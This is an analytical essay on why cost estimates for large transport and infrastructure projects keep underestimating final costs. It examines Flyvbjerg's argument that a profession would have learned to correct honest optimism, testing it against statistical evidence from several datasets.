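# Why decades of experience have not corrected cost forecasts for large infrastructure projects

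## How a project's cost is forecast and how the error is measured

Professional forecasters, mostly engineers, economists and planners, estimate what a railway, road, bridge or tunnel will cost before a government or company builds it. Their forecasts are too low far more often than too high, and in several records that span decades, the gap between forecast and final cost has not narrowed. Experience should help correct an error that is usually in the same direction, and researchers have argued since at least the 1980s about why it apparently has not done so in this field.

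According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026), Britain's High Speed 2 railway could now cost up to £102.7 billion to build and will not be complete until 2040–43, three to 13 years later than earlier estimates. The Department for Transport and the company building the line had spent £46.8 billion by March 2026, part of it on a northern leg that the government has since cancelled.

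### Who makes the estimate and who relies on it

The forecaster is the person or team that produces the cost estimate. A promoter is a person or body that wants the project built, such as a city, a ministry, a railway company or an elected official. The decision-maker approves or funds the project based on the estimate. These can be three separate parties, but the forecaster often works for the promoter as an employee or consultant.

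*Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress (GAO), describes a scheme through which the federal government helps cities pay for new public transport lines. A local sponsor, typically a transit authority, forecasts the cost and ridership. The Federal Transit Administration rates the proposal and recommends projects to Congress, which votes the money. Federal officials can question the sponsor's forecasts. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) reviews work by Mackie and Preston, who thought that promoters tend to own the information in transport appraisal generally.

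### From first idea to final bill

At its simplest, a cost estimate is a list of quantities multiplied by unit prices, such as metres of track multiplied by the price per metre. The forecaster then adds land, design fees, expected inflation and a contingency, which is money reserved for unforeseen problems. Early in a project, much of the list is guesswork because basic decisions, such as where to put the stations, have not been made.

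The extension of the Washington Metro towards Dulles Airport in Virginia opened in 2014. It is a useful example because the Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) records its estimated cost at three dates. The figures are in year-of-expenditure dollars, meaning that each amount is in the prices of the year when the sponsor spent the money or, for an estimate, expected to spend it.

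Planning for a line like the Dulles project starts with a transport problem in a particular corridor. Planners compare several ways of dealing with it, and the local authorities choose one. The cost figure used in that choice is a planning estimate, which the sponsor usually carries into the next phase, preliminary engineering. The Dulles project entered preliminary engineering in 2004 with an estimate of $1,521 million.

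Sponsors then take the plan through environmental review and public consultation. They settle the station sites, the size of the car parks, the maintenance depot and the measures to protect the surroundings. When the Dulles project entered final design in 2008, the estimate was $2,988 million, almost twice the 2004 estimate.

The federal government signed its grant agreement for the line in 2009, when the project was estimated to cost $3,142 million. By this point a sponsor has normally defined the scope and schedule and set the contingency. The sponsor also has a strong reason to keep the cost from rising, since any increase after signature must be covered with non-federal money.

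Tendering tests the estimate against the market, because contractors' bids replace the forecaster's unit prices. The sponsors of two recent American lines told GAO that their projects had cost 14 percent and 9 percent less than predicted because of unexpectedly low bids and unspent contingency. Delays, lawsuits, land purchases and changes of plan can still raise or lower the cost during construction. The Dulles extension cost $3,047 million, slightly less than the sum in the grant agreement.

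Nearly all of the increase therefore came before final design, and other projects show a similar pattern. Among the 29 American projects that the Federal Transit Administration examined, 24 percent of the estimates at the start of preliminary engineering fell within 10 percent of the final cost. The share rose to about 60 percent at the start of final design and 86 percent at the grant agreement. The agency traced the large early gaps most often to schedule delays (ten projects), higher inflation than expected (nine) and changes in what the sponsor was building (nine). Welde, Odeck and Saxebol found that estimates for Norwegian roads grew by 30 to 50 percent in the early planning phase, while the average overrun during implementation was negligible.

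A budget can also become public before the project has much of a design. Young (2026), in *Northern Powerhouse Rail risks becoming 'another HS2', MPs warn*, reported that this rail scheme in the north of England had a £45 billion budget but no detailed design after 12 years. MPs called the budget "decoupled from reality".

### Cost overrun and constant prices

The usual measure of the error is the cost overrun:

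cost overrun (%) = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost × 100

A negative result means that the project cost less than estimated. The estimate used in the formula is called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. The Dulles extension overran its 2004 figure by 100 percent and its 2008 figure by 2 percent, but cost 3 percent less than the figure in its grant agreement. Most large studies use the estimate available at the decision to build, though researchers dispute whether that is the right baseline and when the decision is actually made.

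Inflation complicates the sum. If a forecaster states a cost in the prices of one year and the builder pays in the prices of later years, part of the difference is only the falling value of money. Analysts remove it by converting all the payments to the prices of a single year, and they call the results constant prices. Take an invented bridge with an estimate of £1,000 million in 2015 prices, for which the owner pays over three years:

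| Year | Amount paid (£m) | Construction price index (2015 = 100) | Amount in 2015 prices (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 330 | 110 | 300 |
| 2019 | 460 | 115 | 400 |
| 2020 | 600 | 120 | 500 |
| Total | 1,390 | | 1,200 |

Each entry in the last column is the amount paid, divided by the index and multiplied by 100. Comparing £1,390 million with £1,000 million gives an overrun of 39 percent, but in constant prices the overrun is 20 percent.

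On a slow project in inflationary years, the correction for inflation can be very large. Boston's Central Artery/Tunnel, the "Big Dig", moved an elevated motorway underground. The National Academies' *Completing the "Big Dig"* (2003) gives the original estimate as $2.6 billion in 1982 dollars and the total forecast by 2002 as $14.6 billion. Comparing those figures directly gives an overrun of about 460 percent. The project's managers had applied a construction price index to each year's spending, as in the table, and attributed roughly $6.5 billion of the growth to inflation. Subtracting that leaves about $8.1 billion in 1982 dollars, an overrun of some 210 percent. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, put the overrun at 275 percent as of the opening, also in constant dollars. The two calculations use different cost totals and probably different conversions,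 so even a constant-price figure deserves some caution.

The measured overrun depends heavily on the choice of price index, since construction prices and consumer prices change at different rates. In *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, a study of 78 projects, Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012) asked experts which construction indices suited roads and which suited railways, then converted all costs to 1995 prices. They excluded value-added tax but left the contingency reserve in the estimates, as is common, so the overruns in their data include only spending beyond that reserve.

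Most such studies count only construction costs. Forecasts of loan interest can be even less accurate. By Flyvbjerg's figures, the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France ran 80 percent over budget for construction and 140 percent over for financing.

### Random error and bias

Nobody can forecast the cost of a tunnel exactly, and a wrong forecast is no evidence of a fault in the forecaster. What matters for the puzzle is how the errors behave in bulk. One can split the overrun on any project into two parts:

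overrun on a project = bias + random error

The bias is the average overrun across all projects of that kind. The random error is a project's overrun minus the bias. It is positive on some projects and negative on others, and it averages zero by definition.

Suppose a transport ministry builds 100 roads and its forecasters make large but purely random errors. Some roads cost 30 percent more than forecast and others 30 percent less, so the total cost is close to the total budget, though the ministry may still have chosen some of the wrong roads. Now suppose the forecasters are also biased, so that roads cost an average of 20 percent more than forecast. The random errors still offset one another, but the ministry goes about 20 percent over budget, and building more roads would not reduce that percentage.

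"Bias" in this sense is a property of a set of numbers, not a claim about anyone's motives or state of mind. A forecaster who understates costs on purpose and one who honestly overlooks risks can produce identical statistics.

### How large the error is

Most of the later debate starts from the figures in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002). The researchers collected data on 343 transport projects and discarded 85, mainly because the cost data were unreliable or the overrun had been calculated before the work was finished. The remaining 258 projects were in 20 countries, opened between 1927 and 1998, and were worth about $90 billion in 1995 prices, with individual projects ranging from $1.5 million to $8.5 billion. For each project, the researchers compared the final construction cost with the estimate at the decision to build, in constant prices.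 If that estimate was missing, they used the closest available one, usually from a later date, which tends to make the overrun look smaller.

| What was built | Average overrun (%) | Projects in the sample | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4 | 167 | 29.9 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8 | 33 | 62.4 |
| Rail | 44.7 | 58 | 38.4 |
| All three together | 27.6 | 258 | 38.7 |

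Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects. If overruns and underruns were equally likely, the probability of a split this lopsided would be below one in a thousand. Chance is also unlikely to explain the average overrun. With 258 independent projects and a standard deviation of 38.7 percentage points, chance would typically move the average by about 2.4 percentage points, and the observed average is more than eleven times that amount.

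The standard deviation measures how widely single projects scatter around the average. Adding 28 percent to every estimate would have cancelled the average error but left most of the scatter, so the forecasts in this sample had a large random error as well as a bias. The overall average also depends a good deal on the mix of project types, since roads make up nearly two thirds of the sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that pooling the three types is not strictly appropriate.

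They included all 258 projects for which they could get usable data, rather than a random sample. They suspect that this makes their averages too low, because managers of badly overrun projects have reason to withhold their accounts. As support, they cite a group of Swedish road projects from a government audit, whose average overrun was significantly higher than that of the roads in the full sample. This single comparison from one country makes their suspicion plausible, but it does not show how large the distortion is or whether it has the same direction everywhere.

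### Four candidate explanations

Technical error covers poor data, crude methods, inexperience and the difficulty of knowing what lies underground. If technical error is the cause, forecasters are trying to get the number right but lack the means. Better models, better records and more experienced staff should then reduce the error.

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. A forecaster with this bias sincerely believes the low figure, and the promoter often does too. Psychologists call one form of it the planning fallacy, in which people stay optimistic about their own plan even though they know that similar plans overran.

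Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. Projects compete for limited money, and those that look cheaper have a better chance. Flyvbjerg calls this lying, in the ordinary sense of making a statement to deceive.

A selection effect can produce overruns even when every forecaster is honest and the estimates are right on average. Suppose twenty proposed bridges would all cost the same to build, but random errors make some estimates too high and others too low. A minister who can afford five will tend to pick the five with the lowest estimates, and those are mostly the bridges whose costs the forecasters underestimated. The five overrun, while the bridges with overestimated costs are not built, so nobody learns what they would have cost.

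## The argument that a profession would have corrected an honest bias

Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured the overruns on 258 projects and sorted the possible causes into technical, economic, psychological and political ones. The economic and political explanations both involve deliberately understating costs, mostly for money in the first and for power in the second. The psychological explanation is honest optimism, which the researchers agreed could produce the pattern in their data. They rejected it as the main cause because forecasters had kept making the same error for 70 years.

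### The argument step by step

The learning argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Cost estimates for transport projects have been too low on average for about 70 years, and the gap has not narrowed.
2. People learn from experience.
3. A profession learns more reliably than one person does, because its members pool what they know.
4. Forecasters could find out how earlier estimates had turned out.
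5. If honest optimism were the main cause of the low estimates, it would therefore have shrunk over those 70 years, and the estimates would have become more accurate.
6. The estimates have not become more accurate, so honest optimism is not the main cause.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues don't state the fourth premise, but their argument needs it, since nobody can learn from results they never see. They accept that someone producing a first or second estimate without advice from experienced colleagues may well be honestly optimistic, and that this could explain individual overruns. But they don't find it credible that a whole profession stayed honestly optimistic for seven decades.

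"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" is more cautious in its body than in its abstract. The abstract rules out error and names lying as the best explanation for the underestimates. The body states that lying has not been finally proved to be the main cause, and proposes interviewing or surveying a large number of forecasters about their intentions.

### The parallel case against technical error

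Most earlier studies had blamed technical error for inaccurate forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues objected that if forecasters were only struggling with an uncertain future, their estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and they are not. They also argued that better methods and more experience should have made the estimates more accurate, yet several decades of spending on data and methods had no visible effect.

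The objection that technical errors would produce both high and low estimates holds only for random errors. A technical fault can also push every estimate in the same direction. The builders of the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, added safer level crossings, better pavements and new fences to the original plan, at substantial cost. Early estimates omit many such items, and adding them later nearly always raises the cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that promoters often leave them out on purpose, but a hurried engineer could easily leave out the same ones.

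They reply that nobody can predict which geological or safety problem will affect a particular tunnel, but past tunnels show that some such problem is likely and roughly how much it adds to the cost. A forecaster can therefore allow for problems without being able to name them. This seems right, but it again relies on learning, because it assumes that forecasters had the results of past tunnels and could use them. The case against technical error therefore rests on much the same premises as the case against optimism.

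Cantarelli and colleagues later repeated the technical half of the argument in their study of 78 Dutch projects. They found no significant change in overruns over time and ruled out technical explanations as the main cause. Unlike the 2002 paper, theirs says explicitly that better methods would produce better estimates if all other factors stayed constant. But projects may have become harder to forecast over the same decades, in which case forecasters could have learned a good deal and still shown no improvement. The largest overrun in the Dutch data, 164 percent, was on the country's first bored tunnel, so forecasters had no earlier Dutch example to learn from.

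### What promoters may have learned instead

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that 70 years of experience had taught promoters "that cost underestimation pays off", and that the industry had settled into an equilibrium, a stable state in which nobody gains by behaving differently.

Suppose two cities compete for one national grant to build a railway. One submits a realistic estimate and the other a low one, so the second city's railway looks like better value and wins. By the time the cost rises, construction is under way and nobody wants to abandon a half-built line. The penalty for the bad forecast is small. Officials in both cities can see that low estimates win grants, and the next round of estimates is no more accurate than the last. In an opinion piece for the construction magazine ENR, Flyvbjerg wrote that nobody was learning from past mistakes or, more likely, "no one wants to learn".

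Incentives could keep cost estimates low for decades without anyone lying. If funders keep choosing the projects that look cheapest, sincerely optimistic consultants will win more work than realistic ones, and over time the profession will contain more optimists. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that optimism calculated from incentives is really deception. That is fair, but these consultants believe their estimates and are not lowering them to win work.

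### One forecaster and a whole profession

Flyvbjerg and colleagues claim that a person learns from experience and that a profession does too. They consider the second claim stronger, since they find it "even more unlikely" that an entire profession would fail to learn.

A single engineer may have little to learn from. A large project can take ten years or more from decision to opening, so someone with a 35-year career may see the results of only a few of their own estimates. Chance would typically move the average of four projects like those in the 2002 sample by about 19 percentage points (the standard deviation of 38.7 divided by the square root of 4). An engineer whose four projects overran by 28 percent on average could therefore reasonably blame bad luck. With eight projects the figure falls to about 14 points, half the average overrun, and bad luck becomes hard to believe. Many engineers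 on very large projects never see eight finished, but an office that completes several projects a year would have the evidence quickly.

The claim that a profession would have corrected an honest bias looks stronger than the same claim about individuals. A profession can combine results from hundreds of projects, train newcomers, write standards for contingencies and have experienced members check the work. The 2002 paper based its argument on the human ability to learn, but in 2005 Flyvbjerg based it on the nature of professional expertise, which is constantly tested through scientific analysis, critical assessment and peer review.

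But even if every engineer learns quickly, the profession learns only if five other conditions hold. Someone has to record final costs in a form that others can compare with the estimates, and someone has to collect those records. The results then have to reach the people making the next estimates, who must regard them as relevant to their own project. Finally, their employers must let them use the higher figure. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

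Something similar may happen with the Olympics. Percival's *What 64 Years of Olympic Cost Overruns Can Teach US* summarises a study of 23 Games in which researchers found skilled staff and plenty of learning within each Games, but no sustained fall in overruns between 1960 and 2024. If they are right, this is evidence against the premise that a profession pools its experience, but not against the premise about individuals.

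The argument may also cover people who do not belong to a profession. The 2002 paper refers to a profession "of forecasters and promoters", but a mayor who promotes a metro line may do so only once and has no professional body to consult. The argument is more plausible if it covers only specialist forecasters.

### Whether forecasters could see the results

Some of the best evidence against the unstated premise is in the appendix to the 2002 paper, where Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain how hard it was to find out what projects had actually cost. Public accounts seldom track a project's total cost over the five, ten or more budget years it takes. Companies keep their figures from competitors, and owners of all kinds withhold embarrassing ones. The researchers took four years to assemble and refine their sample, and they report that getting reliable data on even a single project is often very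 slow or impossible.

They also say that only one earlier study, covering 66 transport projects, had come close to a large sample, and that its author had not corrected for inflation. Researchers still disagreed about whether the estimates were accurate. Pickrell concluded in 1990 that they were highly inaccurate, while Nijkamp and Ubbels called them rather correct in 1999. It is odd to blame forecasters for ignoring a pattern for 70 years when specialists still disagreed about whether it existed.

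Forecasters probably knew without a database that costs usually rise, because overruns were so common that anyone in the business would have noticed them. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, cost three times the estimate made the year before construction began. A defender of the learning argument can therefore reasonably doubt that the forecasters' optimism was completely innocent. But knowing that costs usually rise is much less useful than knowing by how much. A forecaster who knows only that projects tend to overrun cannot tell whether to add 10 percent or 45 percent, and has little evidence to show a client who objects to adding anything.

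### What the elimination leaves out

The learning argument infers lying by ruling out other explanations, so it is weaker if it overlooks any. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui accept that deception and unjustified optimism affect some projects, but they call the choice between error and lying a "false dichotomy" that ignores how complicated large projects are. For example, they say politicians often announce a cost well before engineers have produced detailed drawings.

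The charge fits the subtitle of the 2002 paper, "Error or Lie?", better than it fits the analysis, which considers four kinds of explanation. But the list has gaps, such as the selection effect. If selection causes the overruns, they could persist for a century, because experience can't correct optimism that the forecasters don't have.

Cantarelli and colleagues considered a possibility missing from the list, which is fraud by contractors. Such fraud raises the final cost whatever the forecaster believed or intended. In 2000 a large fraud came to light in the tendering for Dutch government projects, and the authorities began to manage projects more strictly. Projects approved before 2000 overran by 18.8 percent on average, while those approved later cost 18 percent less than estimated. The later group made up only 7 percent of the projects, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect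 of fraud. It also counts slightly against the premise that estimates never improve.

Another problem with the learning argument is that it also applies to the people who receive the estimates. If promoters had been understating costs for 70 years, ministers, legislators and bankers should have learned to add a margin of their own, and understating would have stopped working. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this did not happen. They describe the 1987 prospectus for the Channel Tunnel, in which Eurotunnel's directors told investors that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Two hundred banks passed the figures on. People bought the shares even though, in the researchers' view, one major project after another had already disproved the assumption that everything would go to plan.

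So the investors either failed to learn from the record or never saw it, and either possibility makes it easier to believe the same of forecasters. Many decision-makers may not be deceived. A minister could plausibly know that the estimate is too low and approve it anyway, because the minister wants the railway and will have left office when the bill arrives. Small shareholders are much less likely to have knowingly risked their own savings on an estimate that was too low.

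### The exchange in the *Harvard Business Review*

In a July 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article, the business strategy researcher Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that executives' plans go wrong largely because executives are optimistic. They recommended taking the outside view, which means forecasting from the results of similar projects rather than from the details of one's own plan.

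At the editor's invitation, Flyvbjerg replied in a letter, *Delusions of Success* (2003), published in December under the same title as the article. He praised the account of optimism but thought it underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts, which he and his colleagues called the Machiavelli factor. He argued that adjusting a forecast because the boss wants it is deception. He also repeated the learning argument and extended it to outside specialists. Organisations often bring in such forecasters, as Lovallo and Kahneman recommended, and he found it especially hard to believe that whole professions of them would stay optimistic decade after decade.

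The planning fallacy is optimism about one's own plan, so hired consultants, who are assessing someone else's, may be less prone to it. But they usually work for the promoter, so they may still face commercial pressure to produce a low forecast.

Lovallo and Kahneman opened their reply, in the same issue, by identifying the assumption that people, and experts in particular, learn from other people's mistakes as well as their own. They wrote that this assumption "can be challenged on a number of grounds" (quoted in Flyvbjerg, 2021, *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*).

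The planning fallacy is one reason an honest bias could persist despite experience. People who commit it disregard how similar plans turned out, so another decade of overruns only adds to the evidence they disregard. The learning argument works against a simpler optimism, that of forecasters who have not yet seen the results. To use it against the planning fallacy, Flyvbjerg would first have to show that experience corrects the fallacy, which psychologists can test directly in the laboratory. The fact that forecasts have not improved cannot settle the question, because that is what one would expect if experience did not help.

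The disagreement had practical consequences. Flyvbjerg pointed out in the letter that executives who are honestly deluded will welcome a method that gets forecasts right, but those who are deliberately falsifying the numbers will have little reason to adopt it.

### How Flyvbjerg's reading changed

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman continued their discussion privately. Kahneman wanted to see political pressure at first hand, so Flyvbjerg arranged for him to interview senior officials at the Regional Plan Association, which works on infrastructure in the New York area. The two men came to agree that optimism and misrepresentation both matter, and that their balance depends on the political pressure. Optimism dominates when the stakes are low, as in most laboratory experiments, but misrepresentation is likely to dominate when a minister must have a particular railway, though optimism is still present.

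Flyvbjerg also went on to write with Lovallo, one of his opponents from 2003. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) treats delusion and deception as two models for explaining failed projects. Kahneman changed his position too, writing in 2011 that errors in initial budgets "are not always innocent".

In 2021 Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester published *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, a study of 2,062 public projects built between 1927 and 2013. In ENR's news report on the study, *Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, Flyvbjerg explained why the forecasts had not improved. He said a rationalist would expect people to learn over time, but a behavioural scientist would not particularly expect it, because people "had the same brains in 1927 as in 1960 and 2013" and therefore had the same biases and made the same errors.

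In 2002 Flyvbjerg rejected honest bias as the main cause because forecasts had not improved, but in his 2021 remark the lack of improvement is what we would expect from an honest bias. Elsewhere he uses "behavioural bias" broadly, to include deliberate misrepresentation. But a remark about brains is hard to read that way, and the biases that ENR lists from the study include optimism, overconfidence and neglect of probabilities.

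Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the effect of the change easy to see:

odds of deception over optimism, after seeing the record = odds before × (chance of a flat record if deception is the cause ÷ chance of a flat record if optimism is the cause)

Suppose someone at first thinks deception and optimism equally likely, and gives deception a 90 percent chance of producing a flat record. If honest optimists nearly always learn, optimism might have only a 10 percent chance of producing one. The flat record then makes the odds nine to one in favour of deception, which is roughly the reasoning of 2002. But if honest bias is a lasting part of human thinking, optimism might also have a 90 percent chance of producing a flat record. The odds then stay at one to one, and the record doesn't favour either cause. It would favour optimism only for someone who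 thought deception more likely to fade.

Flyvbjerg still argues for misrepresentation in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases*, also from 2021. He maintains that research has falsified optimism as a complete explanation and that political bias is probably the main explanation on very large projects. This position is consistent because he also relies on interviews in which planners and consultants admit to pressure. But he can no longer easily count the absence of learning as evidence for misrepresentation.

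Unchanged brains explain the persistent errors only if nobody introduces methods or rules that compensate for the bias. Such measures do not require a different brain. According to ENR, the study recommends correcting forecasts by systematic reference to earlier projects, rewarding and punishing forecasters according to their accuracy, and having independent auditors check the work.

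## What the long records of estimates and costs show

The learning argument depends on the claim that cost estimates have not become more accurate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested that claim in 2002, and researchers have since tested it on other sets of projects. Most found no improvement, but some of the tests could easily have missed a moderate one, and the older American records are mixed.

### The 2002 test

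Flyvbjerg and colleagues included old projects in their sample to see whether accuracy had changed. They knew the year of the decision to build for 111 of the 258 projects. When they plotted cost overruns against that year, on a chart covering 1910 to 1998, they saw no pattern.

They then used an F-test to check whether a project's year helps predict its overrun. The p-value was 0.22, which means that if the year made no difference, chance would still produce a relationship at least this strong 22 percent of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

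They ran a second test with the year of completion, which they knew for 246 projects, and got a p-value of 0.28. This sample was larger, which helps, but the year of completion is a poor guide to when forecasters made their estimates. A railway that opened in 1990 could have an estimate from 1985 or from 1975. Slow projects also tend to have larger overruns, so this test cannot separate the effect of the date from the effect of the duration. Flyvbjerg and colleagues made the same point in a 2003 article and preferred the year of decision.

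The researchers concluded that underestimation had not decreased and was of the same order of magnitude as 10, 30 and 70 years earlier, and they listed this among findings they called "all highly significant". Flyvbjerg later made a stronger claim in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), writing that "overrun is constant for the 70-year period". But a p-value of 0.22 is not significant, and it means only that the researchers could not rule out a constant overrun, not that the overrun was constant. The statement about orders of magnitude is easier to defend, because a fall from 35 to 20 percent would be consistent with it.

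### How large an improvement the test could have missed

A test may find no trend because there is none, or because the data are too few and too scattered to reveal it. For a straight line fitted to n projects, the 95 percent margin of error on the slope is roughly

margin = 1.96 × s ÷ (d × √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the overruns and d is the standard deviation of the decision years. In the 2002 sample s is 39 percentage points. Flyvbjerg and colleagues do not give d, so assume that it was 15 years. For 111 projects the margin is then

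1.96 × 39 ÷ (15 × √111) ≈ 0.48 percentage points a year

or about 14 points over 30 years. A real fall of 10 points, say from 33 to 23 percent, is smaller than this margin, so the test could easily have missed it. The same assumptions give the chance of a significant result for falls of different sizes:

| Real fall in the average overrun over 30 years | Chance of detecting it with 111 projects | Chance of detecting it with 246 projects |
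|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | 17% |
| 10 points | 27% | 52% |
| 20 points | 77% | 98% |
| 30 points | 98% | over 99% |

These figures depend on d, the assumed spread of the decision years. If d were 20 years instead of 15, the margin for 111 projects would shrink to about 11 points over 30 years, which is still more than 10.

The p-value also suggests that the fitted line was not flat. Flyvbjerg and colleagues do not report the slope, but under the same assumptions, a p-value of 0.22 corresponds to a rise or fall of about 0.3 points a year, or 9 points over 30 years.

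How strongly the 2002 result supports the learning argument depends on how fast an honest profession should have learned. If forecasters had removed the bias, with the average overrun falling steadily from 56 percent to zero over 70 years, the test would have detected the change about nine times in ten, so the result is good evidence that this did not happen. If they had only halved the bias, from 37 to 19 percent, the test would have missed the change about four times in five.

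The result is therefore only weak evidence for no learning over slow learning. If overruns never changed, the chance of a non-significant result was 95 percent. If they fell by 10 points every 30 years, the chance was 73 percent. By Bayes' rule, the result should raise the odds of no learning relative to slow learning by a factor of only 1.3 (0.95 ÷ 0.73).

To show that accuracy has not changed, researchers can choose the smallest fall that would matter and collect enough data to exclude it. With the same scatter, reducing the margin of error to 5 points over 30 years would take more than 900 projects.

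### Roads, railways and bridges in a single test

Flyvbjerg and colleagues called it inappropriate to pool roads, railways and bridges because their average overruns differ so much, and said they would consider each type separately in the rest of their analysis. However, they report one p-value for change over time across the 111 projects and another across the 246. They may have allowed for project type in the calculation, but they do not say so and give no result for any one type.

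Pooling can hide an improvement if the mix of projects changes. Take an invented country that builds 100 projects in each of two periods:

| | Roads | Average overrun on roads | Railways | Average overrun on railways | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | 80 | 25% | 20 | 50% | 30% |
| Late period | 50 | 15% | 50 | 45% | 30% |

Forecasts for both roads and railways became more accurate, but the average error stayed at 30 percent because railways, whose forecasts were less accurate, made up a larger share of the projects the country built. A shift toward roads could lower the average even if forecasts for neither type had improved.

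*What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2004), a companion article by the same researchers, analyses 111 projects for which they knew the time from decision to opening. These are probably the same 111 projects, since calculating that time requires the year of decision. They are 38 railways, 33 bridges and tunnels, and 40 roads, so roads make up 36 percent of the group, compared with 65 percent of the full sample.

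This mix weakens the test further. Overruns vary most among bridges and tunnels, and all 33 of those projects are in the smaller group of 111. If overruns for each type varied as much as in the full sample, the standard deviation for the 111 would be about 46 points, and the margin would be about 17 points over 30 years. Testing each type separately would avoid the changing mix, but with so few projects of each type the margins would be wider, at about 18 points for roads, 24 for railways and 43 for bridges and tunnels.

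### The 2021 dataset and large dams

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) used a much larger dataset of 2,062 projects in 104 countries, with cost data for 1,603 of them. As in 2002, it compared the final cost with the estimate at the decision to build, after removing inflation. The average overrun was 24 percent for roads, 40 percent for railways, 32 percent for bridges and 36 percent for tunnels. Flyvbjerg and Bester report that they tested whether the bias had shrunk over time and found that it had not. They describe it as constant from 1927 to 2013.

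The study reports no slope, p-value or margin of error for this test. A second set of statistical models showed "only few and small significant differences" between project types, regions and periods. The study does not report whether any of these differences were between periods or, if so, whether forecasts had become better or worse. Small differences are compatible with the study's main point, that the bias persisted throughout, but they do not mean the bias was constant.

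If these overruns were scattered like those in the 2002 sample, 1,603 projects would reduce the margin to about 4 points over 30 years, enough to settle the matter for most purposes. But the new data contain far more extreme values. Their kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers are, is 724, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. With 1,603 projects, this is possible only if at least one project lies 27 or more standard deviations from the average and accounts for at least 45 percent of the total variance (724 ÷ 1,603). An ordinary trend line would depend heavily on that project's date. Flyvbjerg and Bester may have avoided the problem by using ranks instead of percentages, as they did in other tests, but they do not say how they tested for change.

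The 2021 result is also not an independent check on the 2002 result, because Flyvbjerg and his associates built the larger dataset by adding to the original 258 projects over two decades.

Dams have the largest average overrun of the eight project types in the dataset. An earlier study, *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014), found overwhelming evidence that budgets for large hydropower dams are systematically too low, even before counting inflation and interest. An essay by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the study's average overrun as 96 percent in constant dollars, for 245 dams in 65 countries. Flyvbjerg and Bester's table also gives 96 percent, for 243 dams, although their text gives 85 percent. The table is probably right, because only 96 percent is consistent with their overall average of 39 percent.

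A bias this large is hard to attribute to chance, but an average over many decades doesn't show whether it was growing or shrinking. The average also depends on the mix of projects. Dams make up 15 percent of the 1,603 projects, and without them the average overrun would be 29 percent instead of 39. If the share of dams in the data changed over the decades, the average would change even if forecasters became no better or worse.

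### Dutch projects and the bias towards quick ones

Cantarelli and colleagues applied both of the 2002 tests to their Dutch data, again using the estimate at the formal decision to build. They excluded one project that had opened in 1970, leaving 77 that opened between 1991 and 2009. The p-value was 0.964 for the year of completion and 0.119 for the year of decision.

A p-value of 0.964 means that the fitted line was almost exactly flat, which is not strong evidence that nothing changed. The margin of error around the line is wide because the period is short and the overruns have a standard deviation of 40 points. If the openings were spread evenly over the period, the margin is about 1.6 points a year, or 29 points over the 18 years. The average overrun was only 16.5 percent, so the entire bias could have disappeared without the test detecting it.

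The few Dutch projects approved from 2000 onwards did better than the earlier ones, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.048). There is reason for caution, because the recent group is small and contains only quick projects. A project approved in 2003 could be in the data only if it was finished by 2009, while one approved in 1990 had 19 years to finish.

Quick projects have smaller overruns, which can make forecasts seem to have improved when they haven't. In their 2004 article, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that, among projects that took less than 13 years, each additional year between the decision and the opening was associated with an extra 4.6 percentage points of overrun on average. Suppose that half of all projects take four years and overrun by 10 percent, and the other half take ten years and overrun by 38 percent. The true average is 24 percent, whenever the projects are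 approved. But a researcher who collects the data in 2009 will find an average of 10 percent for projects approved between 2000 and 2005, 14 points too low, because the ten-year projects are still under construction.

This distortion can affect any dataset that includes recent decisions but only finished projects, and it always makes recent forecasts look better than they are. It may have affected the 2002 test too. If so, correcting for it would make it less likely that forecasts had improved, which would support Flyvbjerg and colleagues' conclusion.

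### Federal water projects that became more accurate

Records from federal agencies in the United States did show a large improvement decades before the 2002 study. Hufschmidt and Gerin (1970), in *Systematic Errors in Cost Estimates for Public Investment Projects*, examined dams, flood defences and other water projects from 1933 to the early 1960s. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built many of them, had each surveyed their own projects twice. The overruns below compare the combined cost of the projects with their combined original survey estimates, so large projects count for more than small ones.

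| Survey and projects | Number of projects | Overrun without adjusting for prices (%) | Overrun after adjusting for prices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Corps, 1951 | 182 | 124 | 31 |
| Army Corps, 1964, estimates made before 1954 | 116 | 53 | −17 |
| Army Corps, 1964, estimates made from 1954 | 68 | about 0 | −23 |
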